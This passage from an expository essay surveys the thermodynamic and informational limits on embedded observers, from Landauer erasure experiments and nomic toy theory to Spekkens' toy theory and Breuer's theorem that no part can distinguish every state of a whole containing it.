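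Norton later raised an objection that matters more here. Bennett's dissipation-free operations have to run very slowly, with the forces almost in balance, and at the scale of molecules thermal fluctuations then push the process backwards about as often as forwards. For a step to be 19 times more likely to be complete than undone, entropy must increase by k ln 19, or 2.9k, about four times Landauer's k ln 2. One reply is that a large external machine can steer many small steps at once, and that Landauer's bound covers only the heat that the memory gives off. This is a fair defence of the bound, but an embedded observer has to power its own machinery, so the total entropy it produces is likely to be nearer to Norton's figure or above it.

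Kastner argues that measurement defeats the demon after all. On this view, the randomness of a gas is physical indeterminacy and not just ignorance, and the Heisenberg uncertainty principle means that finding out where a molecule is increases entropy. This may be true of measurements of position, but it can't be true of all measurements, because the quantum version of the XOR law copies a bit into a blank record reversibly. That kind of measurement uses up the blank record.

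### Experiments on single bits

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, built a demon that acted on two joined plastic beads in a liquid, each 287 nanometres across. One point of the pair was fixed to glass, so it could only rotate, and an electric field made rotating in one direction like climbing a spiral staircase. A camera measured the angle every 44 milliseconds. If thermal jostling had carried the beads far enough uphill, a computer switched the field 1.1 milliseconds after the measurement, so that they tended to settle on the next step up. The beads gained 0.062 kT more free energy per cycle than the work done on them, which was 28 percent of the most that the information could have provided. With longer delays, the information went out of date and the beads moved downhill. *Lossless Brownian information engine* (2018) reports 98.5 percent for a later engine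 with a single trapped particle.

Bérut and colleagues first published an experimental test of erasure in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. Their memory was a silica bead two micrometres across, held by a laser in one of two neighbouring traps. The left trap stood for 0. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the traps, moved the surrounding liquid to drag the bead left, and raised the barrier again. Slower erasures gave off less heat. A curve fitted to the results levelled off at 0.72 kT for very long erasures, close to the bound of 0.69 kT. Some single runs fell below the bound, which applies only to the average. The figures exclude runs in which the bead ended on the wrong side, and the team used a simulation to estimate the heat from changing the barrier instead of measuring it.

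In *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (2014), Koski, Maisi and colleagues built an engine from two tiny metal islands at about 0.1 K, with one extra electron that could be on either. A detector found which island held the electron, and a rapid voltage change trapped it there. The voltage then returned slowly to its starting value while the electron absorbed heat from its surroundings. Over 2,944 cycles, the engine extracted an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 per cycle. Without a measurement to guide them, the voltage changes would have used about 1.55 kT ln 2 per cycle.

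The energy totals for these experiments all leave out what the cameras, computers and detectors that acted as the demon used. A recent quantum engine has a similar gap in its energy accounting. In *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine*, Wei, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran an engine on a single calcium ion, with measurement replacing the hot heat source, and reached an efficiency of 59.1 percent. They included the energy needed to reset the memory, but they calculated it rather than carrying out the reset. Reading the ion also heated it, so before the next step they had to cool it and prepare it again in the state they had measured.

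Wadhia, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Entropic costs of the quantum-to-classical transition in a microscopic clock*, measured the entropy produced by the recording apparatus. Their clock ticked when a single charge passed through two quantum dots, which are tiny regions of a semiconductor, and a nearby sensor recorded the ticks. The dots produced about 60k of entropy per tick, while the sensor produced between 10⁹k and 10¹¹k, depending on how the researchers read it. When they removed the voltage that drove the charges in one direction, the dots produced no entropy on average, yet the record of hops back and forth still kept time. When they cut the sensor's power too far, the clock stopped working. They conclude that recording is the most fundamental source of entropy in keeping time at this scale. Their data show how much entropy this sensor needed to produce to make a signal that large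 instruments could read, but they are far from showing that every sensor must produce as much.

### Why a perfect quantum measurement would cost infinitely much

All these accounts take for granted that a record can be completely blank. Guryanova, Friis and Huber (2018), in *Ideal Projective Measurements Have Infinite Resource Costs*, asked what happens if the observer has to make its blank record out of something at an ordinary temperature. They list three properties of an ideal measurement:

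- It is unbiased: the record shows each result as often as the object's original state implies.
- It is faithful: the record always matches the state in which the object is left.
- It is non-invasive: the probabilities for the measured quantity are the same afterwards as before.

In the quantum form of the state-counting argument, a faithful measurement requires a pointer that starts with zero probability of being in some of its states. But at any temperature above absolute zero, every state of the pointer has a nonzero probability. By the third law of thermodynamics, cooling the pointer to absolute zero would take infinite energy, infinite time or control over an infinitely complex interaction.

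A nearly perfect measurement takes far fewer resources than a perfect one. Suppose the pointer is a single quantum bit that starts in the wrong state one time in ten. The best unbiased measurement then leaves record and object in agreement 90 percent of the time. With several such bits, the probability of agreement equals the probability that a majority of them start in the right state, which is 97.2 percent for three bits, 99.1 percent for five and 99.97 percent for eleven. Using colder bits also makes agreement more likely. Observers can therefore measure as accurately as they need to, but because a perfect measurement would take infinite resources, no real observer has the perfectly known ready state that the simple models assume.

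### Conservation laws and the size of the apparatus

Conservation laws also limit measurement. An object and an apparatus can exchange a conserved quantity, such as energy or angular momentum, but the total stays the same. The Wigner–Araki–Yanase theorem, which Eugene Wigner, Huzihiro Araki and Mutsuo Yanase developed between 1952 and 1960, applies to any property of the object that is incompatible, in the quantum sense, with the object's share of a conserved quantity. No measurement of such a property can be both perfectly accurate and repeatable.

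Suppose an observer wants to know whether a spin points left or right, and the interaction conserves angular momentum about the vertical axis. Left and right are both equal superpositions of up and down, differing only in the sign between the two parts. If the apparatus starts with a definite amount of vertical angular momentum, the up and down parts lead to different totals. As long as reading the record respects the same conservation law, these parts can't interfere, so the sign doesn't affect the record. An apparatus that starts in a superposition of many different amounts can register the sign, because gaining or losing one unit hardly changes its state.

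The smallest possible mean-square error falls roughly as the inverse square of this spread. A large apparatus can have a very wide spread, so laboratory instruments do not normally run into the limit, but an observer made of a few particles would. *Universal tradeoff relations between resource cost and irreversibility of channels* (2025) extends theorems of this kind to other resources. It shows that a measurement needs an infinite departure from thermal equilibrium to distinguish some superpositions of different energies with certainty.

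### The cost of remembering what does not help to predict

An observer whose record follows a changing signal pays for the part of its memory that goes out of date. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, compared two quantities. The first is the mutual information between the observer's present state s and the present signal x, and the other is the mutual information between that same state and the next signal. The average work lost as heat at each step is at least

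W(lost) ≥ kT ln 2 × [I(s now; x now) − I(s now; x next)]

Suppose a one-bit record always matches a one-bit signal. If the signal never changes, the record also matches the next value, and the lower bound on the loss is zero. If the signal flips one time in ten, the record has 1 bit of information about the present value and 0.53 bits about the next, so at least 0.33 kT is lost per step. If each value is a fresh coin toss, the record has no information about the next value, and at least 0.69 kT is lost. The loss occurs because the record has settled into a state that suits the old signal, and when the signal changes, the correlation disappears without doing any work.

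*Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) points out that the derivation assumes the record relaxes towards equilibrium at a constant temperature between changes in the signal. In *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, Quenneville and Sivak (2018) found in simple models that the loss equals the bound when the signal changes very slowly. An efficient observer of this kind must therefore keep mostly information that helps predict the future. The bound does not apply to a memory that isn't tracking anything, such as a photograph in a drawer, so it doesn't imply that keeping such a memory dissipates energy.

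### Why records are of the past

Observers predict the future but have records only of the past, even though the laws in these models work equally well in both directions of time. The ready state explains the difference. In the two-bit measurement, the observer can read the object's value from the record only if it knows that the record began at 0. The XOR law would also allow a record of the future if the observer somehow knew that the record would hold 0 after a later interaction. A 1 in the record now would then show that the object will be 1 when that interaction happens.

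Observers have no records of the future because they can guarantee a record's ready state only at the start. They blank a record by moving its entropy into the surroundings, and in a world where entropy is increasing this works only forwards in time. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) summarises a similar argument by David Wolpert, that a memory that works like photographic film has to be prepared and that real preparation raises total entropy. Wolpert later developed the argument with Jens Kipper in a 2024 paper. A footnote in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* describes both remembering and predicting as working out an event at another time from present information alone.

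*Information dynamics and the arrow of time* questions whether the second law alone can explain memory. In *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, Mlodinow and Brun (2013) give an argument that doesn't depend on dissipation. They argue that a memory should work whatever state the object turns out to be in, without anyone adjusting the memory's state to match. A memory of the future fails this test because a slight change in the object would spoil the exact arrangement that makes entropy fall in the memory's direction of time. They conclude that even a perfectly reversible memory should record the past.

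### A limited stock of blank records

An observer in a laboratory can send its unwanted entropy outside. In a finite closed system there is no outside, and the number of blank bits sets a limit on what all the observers in it can know. Suppose a closed world consists of 100 bits, of which 60 are random and 40 are known to be 0. Reversible laws keep the total entropy at 60 bits. Choose any m bits as the record and any other n bits as the object. The remaining 100 − m − n bits can hold at most that much entropy, so the record and object together must have at least 60 − (100 − m − n) bits. Taken separately, they have at most m + n. The mutual information is the difference, so

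I ≤ (m + n) − (m + n − 40) = 40 bits

This cannot exceed 40 for any observer or any sequence of measurements. The observer can reverse an old measurement to free its bit for reuse, but it then loses the result.

In practice, the usable stock of blank records shrinks even though the total entropy stays the same, because correlations spread to where no observer can reach them. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024) tracked this spread in two well-isolated ultracold clouds of rubidium atoms. They suddenly cut the coupling between the clouds, then treated one stretch of their length as the system and the rest as its environment. The system's entropy rose, and the largest contribution to the irreversibility was the growing mutual information between the two stretches. In principle, this information could be used to restore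 the original order. An observer confined to one stretch would see only that its surroundings had become more random, and would have fewer blank records.

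## What an observer can learn in a deterministic classical world

An observer's stock of ready states limits how many measurements it can make. How much it learns from each measurement depends on how well it knows those states and which parts of its own state serve as the record. Fankhauser and colleagues built a model in 2024 in which one can work this out exactly. They named it nomic toy theory to emphasize the law-like interactions between observer and object, and Gonda and colleagues extended it to more kinds of observer in 2026. Nothing in the model is random, and every particle always has an exact position and momentum, so Laplace's intelligence could describe it completely. Many observers inside it still face an epistemic horizon, a limit on what they can learn set by the physics and their resources.

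### Particles, records and ready states

The model contains particles that each have one position and one momentum. Its laws are reversible and linear, so each new position or momentum is a fixed sum of multiples of the old ones, such as q + P. The energy can therefore be at most quadratic in positions and momenta. This includes free particles, springs and the pointer coupling gqP, but excludes gravity between two bodies. The model also allows constant shifts, and an observer can ignore part of a system.

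An observer is any set of particles together with a choice of which features of their state make up the record. Gonda and colleagues call these features the manifest variable. An ordinary pointer's record is its position, because someone can read where it is on the scale but not how fast it is moving. The record can range from the observer's entire state to a constant, in which case the observer never learns anything.

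The model allows three kinds of ready state for the pointer, or for whatever else will carry the record. The pointer's state can be unconstrained, half known (for example, with a known position and a completely unknown momentum), or known exactly to the observer.

### Compatible quantities

Whether an observer can learn two quantities together often depends on their Poisson bracket. For two quantities of a single particle, f = aq + bp and g = cq + dp, the bracket is

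{f, g} = ad − bc

so {q, p} = 1 and {q, q} = 0. With several particles, one adds up the contributions from each. Two quantities are compatible if their bracket is zero. The reversible linear laws that the model allows are exactly those that leave all brackets unchanged.

A Poisson variable is a set of mutually compatible quantities. A system of n particles has 2n independent quantities, and a Poisson variable can include at most n of them. The positions of all the particles form one such set. For two particles, the difference in position q₁ − q₂ and the total momentum p₁ + p₂ form another, because their bracket is 1 − 1 = 0. For one particle, a Poisson variable can contain only one quantity, such as the position, the momentum or the sum q + p.

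"Half known" and "position record" are both examples of what Gonda and colleagues call Poisson. A ready state is Poisson if it fixes the values of a Poisson variable and nothing else, and a record is Poisson if it consists of a Poisson variable.

### A particle with nine states

The model also works if positions and momenta take only a few values. Suppose each can be 0, 1 or 2, with arithmetic that wraps around, so that 2 + 2 = 1 and 0 − 1 = 2. A particle then has nine possible states. Let the object have position q and momentum p, and the pointer Q and P. A position measurement is the familiar pointer coupling:

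q → q  p → p − P  Q → Q + q  P → P

Suppose the object has q = 2 and p = 1, and the observer knows that the pointer starts at Q = 0 but doesn't know P. The pointer ends at 2, which is the object's position. The object's momentum ends at 1, 0 or 2, depending on whether P was 0, 1 or 2. The reading narrows both the object's original state and its current state from nine possibilities to three. The observer's uncertainty about each falls by exactly half, from 3.17 bits to 1.58.

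The observer could try to learn the momentum as well, with two pointers. Pointer 1 measures the momentum, which shifts the object's position by P₁. Pointer 2 then measures the position, which shifts the object's momentum by −P₂. Here is what happens to an object with q = 0 and p = 1 if P₁ and P₂ happen to be 2 and 1.

| | Object's position | Object's momentum | Pointer 1 | Pointer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
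| At the start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the momentum measurement | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the position measurement | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The readings are a momentum of 1 and a position of 2. That was the object's exact state between the two measurements, but not before or after them. Fankhauser and colleagues note that quantum mechanics also allows this kind of complete knowledge about an intermediate time. Such knowledge doesn't count as breaking the horizon, because the observer never knows the exact state the object had before the measurements or has after them.

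### Learning about the past, the future or both

The example shows why the model has to separate different kinds of learning. In retrodiction, the observer learns from its final record what state the object had before the interaction. In prediction, it learns what state the object has afterwards. A measurement is repeatable if a second observer who performs it immediately afterwards, with a fresh ready system, gets the same result. A repeatable measurement, such as the position measurement above, reveals something that was true of the object before the interaction and is still true afterwards.

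Gonda and colleagues worked out the horizon for every combination of record, ready state and kind of learning. In the table, "half" means the observer can learn any Poisson variable of the object but nothing more, and "everything" means it can learn the object's exact state.

| Ready state | Record | Retrodiction | Prediction | Repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Poisson | half | nothing | nothing |
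| Unconstrained | whole state | everything | nothing | nothing |
| Poisson | Poisson | half | half | half |
| Poisson | whole state | everything | everything | half |
| Exactly known | Poisson | everything | everything | everything |
| Exactly known | whole state | everything | everything | everything |

The 2024 paper covered only one of these eighteen cases, retrodiction with a Poisson record and a Poisson ready state.

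### Why a pointer observer learns only half

The proof for that case uses matrices, but for a single particle it comes down to one line. Suppose an observer with a position record tries to learn both q and p. It needs two pointers, which end up reading

Q₁′ = q + R₁ and Q₂′ = p + R₂

where R₁ and R₂ are whatever the ready system contributed. The positions of two different pointers are compatible, and the laws don't change brackets, so the bracket of the two readings must be zero. The object and the ready system are separate, so their contributions simply add up:

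0 = {q, p} + {R₁, R₂} = 1 + {R₁, R₂}

R₁ and R₂ are therefore incompatible. A half-known ready state fixes only compatible quantities, so at least one of the readings contains a quantity that the observer doesn't know. In the two-pointer example, this was P₁, which appeared in the position reading.

The same equation shows two ways around the limit. An observer that knows its ready system exactly knows both R₁ and R₂, even though they are incompatible. If both pointers in the example had started with a momentum known to be 0, they would have read 1 and 0, the object's true momentum and position, and the object would not have changed. This is why the limit vanishes in the last two rows of the table. Such an observer can know more about the object than about itself, since its position record captures only half of its own state. It does have to be large enough to hold the record. In Gonda and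 colleagues' construction, an observer made of 2n particles can record the full state of n particles.

The other way to avoid the limit is to use a record that itself contains incompatible quantities. The left side of the equation can then be nonzero.

### Swapping states

As with bits, an observer that knows nothing about its ready system can still learn an object's past state by swapping states with the object. If the object was at (2, 1) and the ready system at (0, 2), the observer ends up at (2, 1). If it can read its whole state, it learns the object's earlier state exactly. An observer with a position record can use the same swap, but it can read only the position, 2.

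The swap is not repeatable, because it leaves the object at (0, 2), and that is what a second observer would find.

In the position measurement, a reading of 2 could mean that the object is at 2 and the pointer started at 0, that both were at 1, or that the object is at 0 and the pointer started at 2. No other interaction would let an observer learn the object's present state using a pointer that could have started anywhere, by the same state-counting argument that applied to bits.

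Gonda and colleagues attribute the difference between retrodiction and prediction to the number of copies of the information that must remain. After a successful prediction, the information is in both the object and the record. Retrodiction requires it only in the record, so the interaction can destroy the original. In their table, prediction is never easier than retrodiction.

### When the observer can read its whole state

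The 2026 results show that Fankhauser and colleagues were only partly right in expecting that an observer with direct access to its own complete state would escape the horizon.

In the two-pointer example, suppose the observer can read the pointers' momenta as well as their positions, and finds P₁ = 2 and P₂ = 1. The position reading of 2 therefore included a kick of 2, so the object started at position 0. The momentum reading of 1 came before a kick of −1, so the object's momentum is now 0. The observer has worked out the object's exact state before and after the measurements, although it only half knew the pointers' ready states. Gonda and colleagues prove that this kind of prediction is possible for objects of any size, using an interaction suggested by Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a single particle, that interaction amounts to the two measurements in the example.

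But the interaction has changed the object from (0, 1) to (2, 0). A second observer who repeated the measurement would find (2, 0) as the starting state, so the measurement is not repeatable. If measurements must be repeatable, the observer can again learn only half of the object's state.

The reason is again a bracket. Suppose a repeatable measurement revealed both q and p. The object's position after the measurement would have to be its old position plus, at most, something known, q + K₁. Somewhere in the record there would be p + K₂, with K₂ also known. The first quantity belongs to the object and the second to the observer, and quantities of separate systems are always compatible, so

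0 = {q, p} + {K₁, K₂} = 1 + {K₁, K₂}

With half-known ready states, the known contributions are compatible with each other, so {K₁, K₂} = 0 and the equation becomes 0 = 1. This contradiction doesn't depend on what else the observer can read about itself, so a more complete record doesn't remove it.

If an observer reads P after a position measurement and adds it back to the object's momentum p, it loses the measurement result. Adding P to p runs the measurement coupling backwards, so it restores the object's momentum but also moves the pointer from q back to 0. Copying P to a third pointer first doesn't help, because after the correction the observer can read only the sum of q and the third pointer's original momentum, which it doesn't know. An observer that knows P before the measurement can avoid this problem by building the correction into the interaction as a constant shift.

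How much the half limit matters for these observers depends on whether it is reasonable to require repeatable measurements. An observer that only wants to know where the object is now, to forecast its motion, doesn't need repeatability. Scientific measurements usually have to be repeatable so that other observers can check the results. There is also a link with copying, since Fankhauser and colleagues show that, with half-known ready states, the quantities that an interaction can copy from one system to another are exactly the Poisson variables.

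### What the observer knows without looking at its record

Gonda and colleagues distinguish between empirical knowledge, which an observer infers from its record, and background knowledge, which it needs to interpret that record. For example, a pointer at 2 can mean that the object's position was 2 or that its momentum was 2, depending on which one the coupling measured. Background knowledge can also be about the object itself, as when the observer prepares the object by swapping it with a half-known ready system.

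An observer that can read its whole state but has only half-known ready states faces a trade-off between what it can know about a system's state in advance and what it can learn from its record afterwards. With a single three-valued particle, the observer can use an interaction that might leave the particle in any of the nine states, and then learn from its record exactly which one it is. Or it can use an interaction that is certain to leave the particle in one of three states, but the record then can't narrow these down any further. The observer can't guarantee in advance that the particle will end up in one particular state.

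### Spekkens' toy theory

The half limit first appeared as a postulate in Robert Spekkens's 2004 paper *In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states*. Spekkens wanted to show that many puzzling features of quantum theory would make sense if quantum states described incomplete knowledge instead of reality itself. He built a toy theory on the knowledge balance principle: an observer with the most knowledge possible about a system's state has exactly as much knowledge of that state as it lacks.

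The simplest system in this theory has four states. Two yes-or-no questions, such as "is it 1 or 2?" and "is it odd?", are enough to identify the state, but an observer can have the answer to only one. The observer can know that the state is 1 or 2, for example, but not which. Six such states of maximal knowledge are possible, and they behave much like six standard states of a quantum bit.

Measurements in this theory must disturb the state. Suppose the observer knows that the state is 1 or 2, then asks whether it is odd and gets the answer yes. The state must have been 1 when the measurement began. If the measurement had left it unchanged, the observer would now know the state exactly, which the principle forbids. The measurement must have scrambled the state, so that it could now be either 1 or 3. According to *Is the quantum state real?* (2014), a review of the debate over what quantum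 states represent, this is the only disturbance compatible with both the principle and repeatable measurements. Spekkens thus infers the disturbance from the limit on knowledge, whereas in nomic toy theory the limit follows from the pointer's unknown kick.

According to the same review, Spekkens imposed the principle by hand, but it could easily come from a lack of fine-grained control over the system. Nomic toy theory is a worked-out version of this suggestion, in which the observer can't control the pointer's momentum.

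The limit that Fankhauser and colleagues derive matches, in every case, the rule that Spekkens introduced in *Quasi-quantization* (2014) to replace the original counting of questions. Under this rule, called classical complementarity, an observer can know a set of quantities together only if they are all compatible, meaning that the bracket of each pair is zero. The two rules agree for systems like the four-state one but differ for three-valued particles. Someone who knew q₁ + q₂ and p₁ + p₂ for a pair of such particles would know two of the four independent quantities and nothing about either particle alone, which the counting rule allows. But the bracket of these two sums is 1 + 1 = 2, so classical complementarity forbids the combination. With two-valued quantities, arithmetic wraps around at 2, so the bracket is zero and the combination is allowed.

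Spekkens' theories reproduce many quantum phenomena, including interference, teleportation and the impossibility of copying an unknown state. For particles with three values, or any other odd prime number of values, the bracket rule gives exactly the predictions of a limited part of quantum theory called the stabiliser subtheory. For two-valued systems, the predictions are close but not identical. Real quantum systems violate Bell's inequalities, but none of these theories can, because every particle in them has definite properties that only local influences can change. Spekkens concludes that quantum theory must involve more than a limit on knowledge about a classical world. The same applies to nomic toy theory. It shows that embedded observers in a deterministic world can meet something like Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but it can't be the hidden mechanism behind all of quantum theory.

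### Where do half-known ready states come from?

The derivation needs ready states that are exactly half known, and the model gives no reason for them. The 2024 paper offered the reason that an observer can see the position of its own pointer but not the momentum. The observer could therefore wait until the pointer happens to be at 0 before starting the measurement, but it couldn't wait for a particular momentum.

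Gonda and colleagues now reject this argument for two reasons. First, waiting for the right value often fails. With ten three-valued pointers, all ten are at 0 only once in 59,049 tries. Second, and more seriously, the laws do not allow the interaction "measure only if the pointer is at 0". Suppose the object is at position 1 and the pointer has no momentum. A pointer that starts at 0 would move to 1, while a pointer that starts at 1 would stay there. Two different starting states would lead to the same final state, which no reversible law permits.

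Hausmann, Nurgalieva and del Rio (2022), in *Toys can't play*, had reached a similar conclusion about Spekkens' theory. They model an observer's memory as a toy system, and measurement as an interaction that correlates the memory with the object. They find that the theory's laws severely restrict what such an agent can do based on its memory. For example, it can't choose between preparing the states "1 or 2" and "1 or 3", because the required conditional operation isn't valid. The theory also rules out some kinds of ignorance. An agent that forgot which of those two states it had prepared ought to conclude that the state is 1, 2 or 3, but the theory doesn't allow a state of knowledge that leaves three of the four possibilities open.

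No process in nomic toy theory can turn an unconstrained system into a ready one, so ready states must come from outside the model. Gonda and colleagues mention a low-entropy beginning of the universe and steady sources such as sunlight, but leave the question largely open. The thermodynamics of blanking a record explains why ready states exist, but not why an observer should know a pointer's position perfectly and its momentum not at all. Cooling a pointer in a trap, as in Theurel's model, narrows the range of both. The observer can then learn both the position and the momentum of an object approximately, with accuracy that depends on the temperature. Nomic toy theory can't represent this, because each quantity in it is either exactly known or completely unknown. Its sharp limit of one half is best read as an idealised version of a gradual trade-off.

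One can also object that the derivation only moves the postulate. Spekkens assumes that observers know at most half about any system, and nomic toy theory assumes that they know at most half about their instruments. The objection is largely right about where the limit of one half comes from. According to the table, an observer making repeatable measurements can learn nothing, half or everything about a system, depending on whether it knows nothing, half or everything about its ready systems. The derivation still shows how ignorance about the instrument leads to ignorance about everything that the instrument measures. It also shows that observers that start with half-known instruments can't use them to prepare exactly known ones, because no allowed interaction makes a ready state more informative.

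### Other limits of the model

The theorems cover only linear laws. Gonda and colleagues point out that small deviations from any classical motion also follow linear laws of this kind, which makes the results somewhat relevant to more realistic forces. They have not proved a general version. The limit depends on these particular laws, whereas David Wolpert derived limits on observers and predictors that hold under any laws.

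The observer also has to start out knowing nothing about the object. If it already knew the object's momentum, a single position measurement would give it both the position and the momentum just before the measurement. Fankhauser and colleagues reply that this earlier knowledge must have come from an earlier interaction, and that a full account has to include that interaction and the disturbance it caused. The two-pointer example includes both, and the limit still holds there.

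The model has only one observer at a time, so it can't yet show how several observers would combine their records. In Spekkens' theory, Hausmann and colleagues found that agents who reason about one another's knowledge never reach contradictory conclusions, but nobody has done the same analysis for the larger range of observers in nomic toy theory. The observer also doesn't choose which measurement to make, because the interaction is given. The object is always separate from the observer, so the exact knowledge that some of these observers achieve never covers a whole that includes themselves.

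## Can a part know the state of the whole?

Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The proof applies to classical and quantum systems, whether or not their laws involve chance.

### Breuer's theorem

Let s be a state of the whole system and R(s) the observer's state when the whole is in s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics*, Breuer represents what the observer can infer as a map from each set of observer states to the set of whole-system states compatible with it after the measurement. For a single observer state r, I(r) is the set of whole-system states that r indicates. The argument needs three premises.

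1. The observer is a proper part of the system. Something outside it can differ while the observer stays the same, so at least two states of the whole contain the same observer state.

2. The state of the whole fixes the observer's record. The observer has no information beyond its physical state, and a given record always indicates the same thing.

3. What a record indicates about the present must be consistent with the record itself. If r indicates that the whole is in state s, then the observer in s must be in state r, so R(s) = r.

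To distinguish two states s₁ and s₂, the observer needs one record that indicates s₁ but not s₂, and another that indicates s₂ but not s₁. By the first premise, some two different states s₁ and s₂ contain the same record r. By the third, r is the only record that can indicate either of them. The observer therefore cannot distinguish them, because r would have to indicate each state without indicating the other, which is impossible.

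This proof does not require the measurement to disturb the object or the observer to be unsure of its ready state. The limit therefore applies even to observers that know their instruments exactly and so escape the horizon of nomic toy theory. The third premise is also hard to reject, since a record that violates it is wrong about its own present state.

### Three bits and a two-bit observer

Suppose a world has three bits. The leftmost bit is the object, and the other two are the observer's record. The world has eight states, but the record has only four.

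| Record | States of the whole that contain it |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 100 |
| 01 | 001, 101 |
| 10 | 010, 110 |
| 11 | 011, 111 |

Each record fits two states of the whole. If all eight states are equally likely, the whole has 3 bits of entropy, and reading the record leaves 1 bit. If the observer used a code in which each record stood for exactly one state, the four records could cover only four of the eight states. With a poorly chosen code, a record could even be wrong every time it occurred. For example, 01 would always be wrong if it stood for 110, because it occurs only when the whole is in 001 or 101.

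Counting states proves that a record with fewer bits than the world cannot distinguish all of the world's states. A world of N bits has 2^N possible states and a record of m bits has 2^m, so each state of the record corresponds, on average, to 2^(N−m) states of the world.

### Why counting fails for continuous states

Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, gives a similar reason for Breuer's result, arguing that the observer can't tell all the states of the whole apart because it has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. This reason isn't enough for continuous states, because a line has as many points as a square. A record with one continuous variable therefore has enough values to label every state of a world with two.

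Let the object and the record each be a number between 0 and 1 with infinitely many decimal places. The observer can use a code that interleaves digits, so that the record's digits in odd positions give the object's value and its digits in even positions give the record's own value. Each state of the whole then has its own label.

Most of these labels describe a state in which the record would have a different value. In the record 0.538271…, the odd-numbered digits encode an object at 0.587…, and the even-numbered digits encode a record at 0.321…, but the record is at 0.538271…. Breuer's third premise excludes such labels, and without it the theorem would not hold for continuous states.

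One could also exclude the code because it relies on ever finer digits of the record to distinguish neighbouring states of the world, and a physical record has limited precision. If only the first six digits are readable, the record has a million distinguishable values, and the counting argument applies again. Breuer's argument is more general because it doesn't assume a limit on precision.

### An observer that knows the whole state

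The theorem rules out a method that would let an observer identify every state of the whole, but it does not show that the observer can never know the actual state. If some states can't occur, the observer may be able to identify all those that can.

In the three-bit world, suppose the middle bit starts at 0 and the observer uses it to measure the object with the XOR law. Afterwards the middle bit always equals the object, so only four states are possible: 000, 001, 110 and 111. Each contains a different record, so an observer that reads 10 knows that the whole world, including itself, is in state 110.

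As with other measurements, the observer has to know the ready state. If the middle bit had started at 1, the record 10 would correspond to the state 010. In this example, knowing the ready state excludes half of the world's states before the measurement.

The digit code can also work if the possible states are restricted. For an object at 0.587…, the record 0.558578… correctly encodes both the object's position and its own value. Its odd-numbered digits, 5, 8, 7, give the object's position, and its even-numbered digits, 5, 5, 8, are the first three digits of the record itself. Each object position has exactly one such record. If something guaranteed that the record always had the matching value, the observer would know the exact state of a continuous world that contains it. Breuer's theorem allows this because the object could no longer change while the record stayed the same.

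### What about the past?

The third premise is about the present. A record of the past doesn't have to describe the observer as it is now, because the observer may have been in a different state then. The theorem therefore doesn't directly limit what an observer can learn about earlier states of the whole.

In a finite world, the number of records an observer can hold does limit what it can know about the past. Four records can't distinguish eight past states, just as they can't distinguish eight present ones. If the observer in the three-bit world swaps its middle bit with the object, it learns the object's old value, but the old value of its own middle bit is now in the object, where the observer can't read it.

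If the law is deterministic and reversible, the limit also applies to the past. Past and present states then match one to one, so if different past states always left different records, different present states would always contain different records too, which contradicts the first premise.

If a law involves chance, a record can contain the exact past state of the whole and no information about the object's present state. For example, the law could interleave the digits of the old object and the old record, write the result into the record, and then give the object a new random value. No known physical process stores infinitely many digits like this, but the example shows that ignorance of the present does not by itself imply ignorance of the past.

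### Can a system measure itself at all?

Some writers draw a stronger conclusion from Breuer's theorem than it supports. Relational quantum mechanics is an interpretation on which a system has properties only relative to other systems, and one of its principles is that no system can measure itself. *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality* (2023) notes that critics have challenged the use of theorems like Breuer's to support this principle, and adopts it as an assumption instead. This seems safer, because the theorem does not rule out all self-measurement. A robot with a thermometer in its battery measures part of itself and could learn a great deal that way without contradicting the theorem, which implies only that the robot will miss some differences in the state of the whole.

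*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) gives a different argument that no observer can observe its own state perfectly. In this model, an observation is a yes-or-no answer contained in the observer's state, and for each state that observes a property perfectly there is an inverted state that gives the opposite answers. Suppose the observer asks whether it perfectly observes one of its own properties. In the inverted state, it answers "no". If this answer is correct, the observation was perfect, so it should have been "yes". Aerts compares this to the liar paradox.

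Svozil's paper on self-inspection also uses a diagonal argument, which assumes that measuring a property always changes it. Critics can reject that assumption for classical systems, where the disturbance can be very small, and can question Aerts's assumption that inverted states always exist. Breuer's proof needs neither assumption. It also doesn't need a self-referring question, so the common comparison between limits on self-description and Gödel's incompleteness theorem fits Aerts's argument better than Breuer's.

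A second observer outside the system can detect the differences that the first one misses. In the three-bit world, it would only have to read the leftmost bit. Similarly, according to the Encyclopedia, only an outside apparatus can measure some of the quantum correlations between an observer and another system. But both observers belong to a larger whole, and the theorem applies to the second observer there. Aerts makes the same point about an observer that checks whether another one observes perfectly.

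### Royce's map

In Breuer's theorem, a record indicates its own state by being in it. A map or a written description must describe its own state explicitly, which seems to lead to an infinite regress. In 1899 the American philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on a level piece of English ground. Since the map is part of England, it must show itself, and the map on the map must show itself too, without end. Royce used the example to argue that a perfect self-representation has infinitely many parts.

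If space is continuous, such a map involves no contradiction. The nested maps shrink towards a single point, which lies exactly on the place it represents. With real ink and soil, the series soon stops. If the country is 500 kilometres across and the scale is 1 to 1,000, the map is 500 metres across, and the maps inside it measure 50 centimetres, half a millimetre, half a micrometre and half a nanometre. The last is only a few atoms wide, so it can't show a country in any detail.

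An ordinary map avoids the problem by leaving out detail. A street map in a town square can show itself as a dot marked "you are here" and be entirely correct at its level of detail.

Breuer's limit applies even to the infinite map. Someone could move a stone in Yorkshire without touching the map, and the map would then be wrong. An observer who could see only the map could not tell whether the stone had moved. The map gives complete knowledge only if something guarantees that it always matches the country, as with the matching digits.

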